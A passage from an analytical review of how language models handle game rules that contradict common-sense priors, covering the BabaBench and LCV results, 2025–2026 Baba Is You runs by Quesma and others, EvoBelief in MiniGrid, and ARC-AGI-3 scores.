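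With feedback, TheoryCoder kept 86% of its Tier 1 performance in Tier 2, about as much as people did and slightly more than LCV. LCV led TheoryCoder by 31 points in Tier 1, 22 in Tier 2 and 10 in Tier 3, so its lead was largest on the levels where a prior cannot hurt performance. Xu and colleagues attribute TheoryCoder's Tier 3 result to errors that build up over repeated repairs. But TheoryCoder's score barely changed from Tier 2 to Tier 3, while LCV's fell by 14 points.

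Once trained, LCV is much faster than TheoryCoder. Xu and colleagues report an average of 8.4 seconds per problem for LCV and 65.2 seconds for TheoryCoder, though GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers and LCV on local hardware.

Feedback is also limited, because it corrects only the rules that come up in play. Aguilar Martín built a small strategy game with a tie-break rule that decides 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of competently played ones. A program without this rule can match every sampled move. Yet a player using such a program won 40.4% of its games against a player with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both had the correct rules. In Baba Is You, random moves might similarly never touch the one object whose rule decides the level.

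### A game engine with lists to fill in

The program that Xu and colleagues print as an LCV solution raises a more basic doubt about what the trained model does. Apart from its eight property lists, the program is well over a hundred lines of fixed code. The lists are printed empty, and the code contains the doubled braces that Python uses in text templates, so the program looks like the template used to generate the training programs rather than something the model wrote. Their diagram of the method also includes a "Canonical Code Generator", which fits this reading.

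If so, the two programs in a training pair are almost identical. For the small board they would differ like this (the filled-in lists are an illustration):

```
BABA IS YOU, WALL IS STOP:    YOU_CHARS = {'b'}    STOP_CHARS = {'w'}
WALL IS YOU:                  YOU_CHARS = {'w'}    STOP_CHARS = {}
```

The model can memorise everything below the lists. To fill them in, it looks up the character for WALL in the legend and copies it into the list named after the property. Neither step requires working out that the arrow keys now move the wall, or even what YOU means.

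This is a sensible engineering solution. Once the lists are correct, the moves depend on the stated rules, not on what the model has read about walls. A prior could still cause mistakes, such as wrongly putting `w` in the STOP list, and paired training may have made them rarer. But copying a character into a list is far easier than planning under a strange rule, so success at it is only weak evidence that the model can reason against its prior.

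Aguilar Martín found a similar limit in newer models. He had models from the GPT-5.4 family write programs for several games, and they reliably encoded the rules that the description stated. When he left one rule out, they didn't recover it from examples of play, even when he chose examples that showed its effect. He calls this "rule translation rather than rule inference". Translation is enough for Baba Is You when the prompt lists every active rule and the model knows what the words mean.

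These results also suggest that a capable model doesn't need LCV's training to write such programs. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a model writes a program for a game from the game's rules and some recorded play, then fixes the errors that automatic tests find.

A short script could do the translation without a language model by reading the rule list from the prompt, looking up each name in the legend and filling in the lists. Running this script with the same engine and search would show how many levels the rest of the system can solve. If it solved all 45 Tier 2 levels, LCV's 11 failures would be the model's mistakes, but if it solved only 34, the engine or the search would be the limit. Xu and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

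The fixed engine also limits which rules LCV can handle. Tier 1's example rules include KEY IS OPEN, but the printed program has no list for OPEN and no code for unlocking a door. A level that depends on opening something would require the model to write new code, which would be a much better test of whether it can turn a rule into a program.

### New maps and new rule combinations

Xu and colleagues tested LCV separately on 30 new map layouts and on three rules that were absent from training (WATER IS PUSH, ROCK IS DEFEAT and WALL IS MELT). The table shows the percentage of levels each model solved. All the models in it wrote code.

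| Method | BabaBench | New maps | New rule combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCV, paired training | 76.4 | 74.3 | 72.4 |
| TheoryCoder | 55.7 | 53.7 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.1 | 53.4 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.9 | 42.6 | 39.6 |

LCV's performance drops only slightly on new maps, so it probably had not simply memorised boards. Its drop on new rule combinations is also small, and similar to that of the other methods.

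However, each new rule attaches a familiar object to a property that already has a list. The model has to put `w` in the MELT list instead of the STOP list, which is the same operation it practised in training. The test shows that the model can fill in the lists for pairs of words it hasn't seen together. Xu and colleagues conclude that it has learned "the grammar of physics", but supporting that conclusion would require a test with properties that have no list.

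Xu and colleagues label the first column "in-distribution", meaning that the test levels are of the same kind as the training levels. LCV's 76.4% in that column equals 107 levels out of 140, the same as its total in the main table. The main comparison is therefore between a model trained on BabaBench's kind of level and models without that training. Xu and colleagues also don't mention keeping the 45 handmade scenarios out of the training set, so some test levels may be variations of training levels.

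Xu and colleagues claim that paired training builds the ability to inhibit priors into the model's parameters. They could check this by repeating the plain-language preference-gap test on Qwen2.5-7B before and after training. If the training weakened the model's prior about walls or helped the model override it, the gap should rise even when the model writes no code. If the training only taught the model to fill in lists, the gap should stay about the same.

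## How 2026 models play the game itself

In BabaBench, models had to write a whole solution without seeing the board change. Most tests on the commercial game's own levels instead let a model make a few moves, see the result and continue. In one such test in July 2025, a Claude model could reliably solve only the first introductory level. By August 2026, five models had solved all eight introductory levels on every attempt, and four of them had solved 14 of the 15 levels in the next stage. Some of these levels have rules that contradict common knowledge about walls and flags.

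### Results from 2024 to May 2026

Cloos and colleagues built *Baba Is AI*, a simplified version of the game, in 2024. According to van Wetten and colleagues' summary of that study, leading models of the time failed to generalise what they knew about changing rules. BALROG adapts *Baba Is AI* into 40 levels for testing language models in text. The text lists the active rules and each object's position relative to the player. In one level, the model has to break WALL IS STOP, form DOOR IS WIN and go to a green door. Llama 3.2 90B beat GPT-4o by a 10% margin in the text version. Most models did worse when they also received pictures.

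In 2025, Van Wetten and colleagues tested six models on 14 simple levels without letting them interact with the game. The researchers read the models' reasoning and recorded the errors in it. GPT-4o made the fewest errors, but its moves often didn't match the solution it had just described. The smaller models confused word blocks with objects, and some thought Baba couldn't move without the rule BABA IS MOVE. On two levels, most models took the rule FLAG IS WIN to mean that the board had a flag, when the player had to create one. These errors concern how the game works, and few look like semantic inertia.

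One solution from Gemini 1.5 Flash went against the usual expectation about lava. It was to break BABA IS MELT, form LAVA IS MELT, which makes the lava disappear, and then form BABA IS WIN.

*Baba is Eval* (2025) connected Claude 4 (Claude Sonnet 4, according to Quesma) to the commercial game. The model received each board as a text grid and could move, undo, restart and get an explanation of the rules. It reliably solved only the first level, which is solved by pressing RIGHT eight times. On later levels it lost track of the rules, misjudged which paths were blocked and failed to detect when it had lost.

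Samplesurium's *Baba is Agent* (2026), a blog post from May, tested eight newer models on the eight introductory levels. Each model had one attempt per level and 20 minutes to finish. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all eight levels, GPT-5.5 seven, Claude Opus 4.7 five and GLM 5.1 four. Three other models solved three each, and MiniMax M2.7 solved only the first.

### Quesma's runs in July and August 2026

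Quesma, a software company, extracted the game's levels and logic from the commercial version and gave models a small set of text commands. A model can enter a string of moves such as `rrd` (right, right, down) and see which objects changed. It can also undo moves, restart the level or print the whole board.

Each model had three attempts at each of the eight introductory levels, with an hour per attempt. Models that solved at least seven could go on to the next stage, the Lake, where they had one attempt per level and several hours if needed. Migdał published the combined results in August in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*. A turn is one exchange between the model and the game's software, and can contain many moves.

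| Model | Introductory attempts solved (of 24) | Average turns per introductory attempt | Lake levels solved (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 24 | 6 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 7 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24 | 53 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 | 8 | 13 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 25 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 23 | 13 | 12 |
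| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5 | 9 | not tested |

No model solved Sunken Temple, a bonus level in the Lake stage. A Twitch streamer playing on the game's release day solved it and finished the stage about four times as fast as Claude Fable 5.

Submerged Ruins, one of the long puzzles in The Lake, also appears in *Baba is Eval* and has a solution of about 160 moves. Eight models solved it in Quesma's runs, so the best models can now solve puzzles far longer than the examples printed for BabaBench, though not necessarily by planning ahead.

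These tests are small. The 95% interval for 14 solved levels out of 15 is 70 to 99%, using the same Wilson formula as for BabaBench. Three successes in three attempts at a single level are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%. The results also stop in August 2026, before the release of GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

The levels have been public since 2019, so a model might have memorised solutions. Quesma used Claude Fable 5 to search 522 winning runs for signs of memorisation. In only one run had the model recalled a walkthrough, which was for the wrong level, and it then won by ordinary search. In another case, Gemini 3.5 Flash mistook the level Jelly Throne for one called Prison, applied Prison's solution and failed. In *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good*, Migdał and Grabowski also found no sign that the models they added later knew the solutions.

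However, the models recognised the game from the board, even though Quesma's prompts named neither the game nor the level, and some recalled useful facts about its mechanics. A model that knows Baba Is You has probably read that walls block only when a rule makes them. This knowledge also comes from training, but it works against the ordinary prior about walls. It can't by itself explain why these models do better than those in BabaBench, because Xu and colleagues named the game in their prompt.

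### The levels that contradict priors

Three introductory levels are directly relevant to semantic inertia. "Now what is this?" has the same layout as the level before it, "Where do I go?", but the objects have swapped roles, so the player controls a wall and flags form the barrier. In "Off limits", skulls protect the flag and their rule can't be broken, so the player has to create WALL IS YOU to control some walls that are already on the far side. In "Grass yard", walls seem to enclose the area but don't block anything.

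The table gives the results from Samplesurium, which reports every level separately.

| Level | Conflict with priors | Models that solved it (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Where do I go? | None at the start | 7 |
| Now what is this? | The player is a wall, and flags block | 7 |
| Off limits | The player must make walls controllable | 3 |
| Grass yard | Walls don't block | 1 |

Seven models solved both levels in the swapped pair, and MiniMax M2.7 failed both, so exchanging the roles didn't change the outcome for any model. It may still have made the second level harder, since Samplesurium reports that models needed a bit more time on it.

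The costs don't show the same increase. A run's cost depends on how much text the model reads and writes, so it's a rough measure of effort. Four of the seven successful models spent more on the swapped level and three spent less. Their combined cost was $1.52 on each level. We might expect the swapped level to cost more just because it has only one main solution, FLAG IS WIN, whereas the first level can be won with either FLAG IS WIN or WALL IS WIN.

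The pair only partly tests contradictory rules, though, because the solution to the swapped level makes the flag the goal, which is a flag's usual role. A model could misidentify what blocks the way and still identify the goal correctly.

Quesma's results agree with this over more attempts. Five models solved every introductory attempt, including all 15 on the swapped level, "Now what is this?". Another five missed only one attempt each across all eight levels. Even if all five misses were on the swapped level, the ten models together would have solved it in 25 of 30 attempts. The same minimum applies to "Off limits" and "Grass yard".

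The two later levels were harder for the models in May, but this isn't clear evidence that priors were the cause. Three models solved "Off limits", three solved each of the two levels before "Volcano", and two solved "Volcano". "Off limits" also tests invention as much as rule-following, because WALL IS YOU isn't on the board at the start and the model first has to think of becoming a wall. That difficulty is closer to functional fixedness than to semantic inertia.

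"Grass yard" had the lowest score, but it needs many precise moves, and its grass really does form a maze around some of the words. Of the seven models that failed, five ran out of time, GLM 5.1 reached its output limit and GPT-5.5 gave up. None of these outcomes shows that the model thought the walls were solid. Two months later, GPT-5.5 solved the level on all three attempts in Quesma's test, where it had more time, more attempts and different tools.

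### What changes when a model can try moves

A model can act on its prior and still win, so these results don't simply refute BabaBench. If the model tries to steer Baba under WALL IS YOU, it can see the mistake after the first move, as a human player would, and undo it. That move would count as semantic inertia with or without feedback, but only the BabaBench score would reflect the mistake.

Repeated tries also raise the success rate without any improvement in how a model handles rules. If a model wins with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of winning at least once in k tries is:

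```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Claude Sonnet 4.5's direct score on Tier 2 is 13%. With p = 0.13 and ten tries, the formula gives 75%. Real tries aren't independent, because a model can learn from a failed try or repeat the same mistake, but the example shows how much the number of tries alone can change a score.

However, the strongest models don't seem to have won by trial and error. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 6 and 11 turns per introductory attempt. Quesma also saw Claude try, in several runs, to work out the whole solution before making any move, much as BabaBench asks models to do. Claude Fable 5's only failed run in July ended when the model used up its reasoning limit this way.

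Migdał noticed the same habit in Qwen3.8 27B, which tried to solve levels in one go without exploring the board and won 5 of 24 attempts. Making more moves isn't enough either, since GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 118 turns and won 15 of 24 attempts. In 2025, Claude 4 could already undo moves and look at the board but still couldn't reliably get past the first level, so the improvement since then must come partly from the models. The set-ups differ too much to measure how much.

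The May test gave models more help than Quesma did. One of its tools listed the active rules, showed where the YOU and WIN objects were and gave the shortest path between them if there was one. Another found a path to any chosen square and avoided only objects that the current rules made dangerous or solid. In "Grass yard", such a tool would plot a path straight through the harmless walls. It applies the rules correctly whatever the model has learned about walls, much as the search program does in LCV.

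*Baba is Agent* reports that GPT-5.5 called the path tool 25 times over the eight levels and Gemini 3.1 Pro called it 19 times. MiniMax M2.7 called it 147 times and solved one level. The tool can correct a model's mistake about which squares are passable, but the model still has to decide which rules to change.

Quesma's commands include no path finder, but the Lake runs mostly used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. These agents can write and run programs, so a model could build its own simulator and search for a solution. Quesma doesn't report how often this happened, so the Lake scores, unlike BabaBench's, can't be attributed to direct play or to code.

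How the software handles a model's memory can matter as much as the tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test on different puzzle games. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The software for Quesma's introductory runs also discarded reasoning between turns, so models had to think through the puzzle again each time. This is partly why Quesma switched software for the Lake.

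None of the models in the May, July or August tests was in the BabaBench table, and the test conditions also differed, so we can't tell how much of the higher success rate comes from the models and how much from the conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro might have done well on these levels with feedback, and Claude Fable 5 might do well on BabaBench without it.

### When nobody states the rule

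In Baba Is You, a model can often correct a wrong prior after one move, because the true rule is written on the board and the effect is immediate. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the rules are hidden and the prior points to the wrong action.

The task is set in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The player has to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. There are three keys, and the red key matches the door's colour but doesn't open it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes, then the green key replaces it without announcement. Two versions of the task each add an unexpected rule. In one, the player can lift the box only when the door is shut and their hands are empty. In the other, using the key only unlocks the door, and the player must put the key down and act on the door again to open it.

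EvoBelief is a system built around a language model whose parameters stay fixed. It stores what it learns as claims that a later observation can prove wrong:

```
H: if condition C holds and the player does A, then Y happens
```

For the first 20 episodes, C could be "holding the blue key in front of the door", A could be "use the key" and Y could be "the door unlocks". The system predicts the result of each action before taking it. If the prediction fails, or if the answer to an open question would change its next decision, it forms one or more claims and may run an experiment to test them. The system can use a claim in later plans only after the claim has held across enough separate episodes, different objects and independent tests. It can narrow or remove a rule when it finds counterexamples, which is how it recovers when the key changes.

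Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a version that made the same kind of predictions but couldn't use learned rules. Both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each percentage comes from 60 episodes.

| Task | No learned rules, before and after the key change | EvoBelief, before and after the key change |
|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0%, 0% | 62%, 95% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed action | 2%, 0% | 78%, 82% |
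| Easier control task | 48%, 50% | 83%, 78% |

The version without learned rules could also see what its actions did, but it almost never succeeded on the first two tasks, so feedback alone didn't overcome the prior. EvoBelief's success rate was similarly low without deliberate experiments, because the important rules never had enough independent support.

Wang and colleagues also swapped all the colour and room names. EvoBelief solved 80.8% of episodes with the swapped names and 69.6% with the originals, so its rules don't seem to depend on what the objects are called.

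No prompt says that the blue key opens the red door, so this experiment doesn't test semantic inertia, and trying the red key first is a reasonable guess. The experiment is useful here because it separates noticing that an expectation was wrong from continuing to use the corrected rule, which happen together in Baba Is You. In that game, a player that controls a wall can read the corrected rule off the board at any time, whereas EvoBelief had to discover, check and store it.

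### Games without named objects

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also removes the names. It is a set of simple turn-based games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and, with no instructions or stated goal, has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with first-time human players.

Models improved very quickly on it. The best verified score was 0.51% at the launch in March 2026, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed these scores at the top:

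| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |

These scores also depend on the software used in testing. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had a best score of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with the adapted version, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

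A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean that a model is free of semantic inertia. The benchmark tests whether a model can discover a rule, not whether it follows one it has been given, as BabaBench does. Nothing in ARC-AGI-3's games is labelled "wall" or "lava", so no familiar name can lead the model to the wrong move.

GPT-5.5 won all 24 introductory attempts at Baba Is You and 13 of the Lake's 15 levels, but scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. Discarded reasoning can't fully explain the low score, because the software in Quesma's introductory runs discarded it too. The difference more likely comes from ARC-AGI-3's lack of instructions or from GPT-5.5's existing knowledge of Baba Is You.

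Priors can mislead a model even when objects have no names. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and found that both models kept mistaking unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. For instance, GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout and wasted moves testing that guess. A similar layout was enough to create wrong expectations. The ring of walls in BabaBench's sample level could mislead a model in the same way.

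Later successes on ARC-AGI-3 often involved writing the rules down precisely. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own compact notation, with symbols for objects, positions and planned actions. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test its predictions against what happened and plan with the corrected version. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this method scored about 99% on the public games. TheoryCoder works in much the same way on Baba Is You, which suggests that a tested program helps models learn unfamiliar rules whether or not familiar names mislead them.
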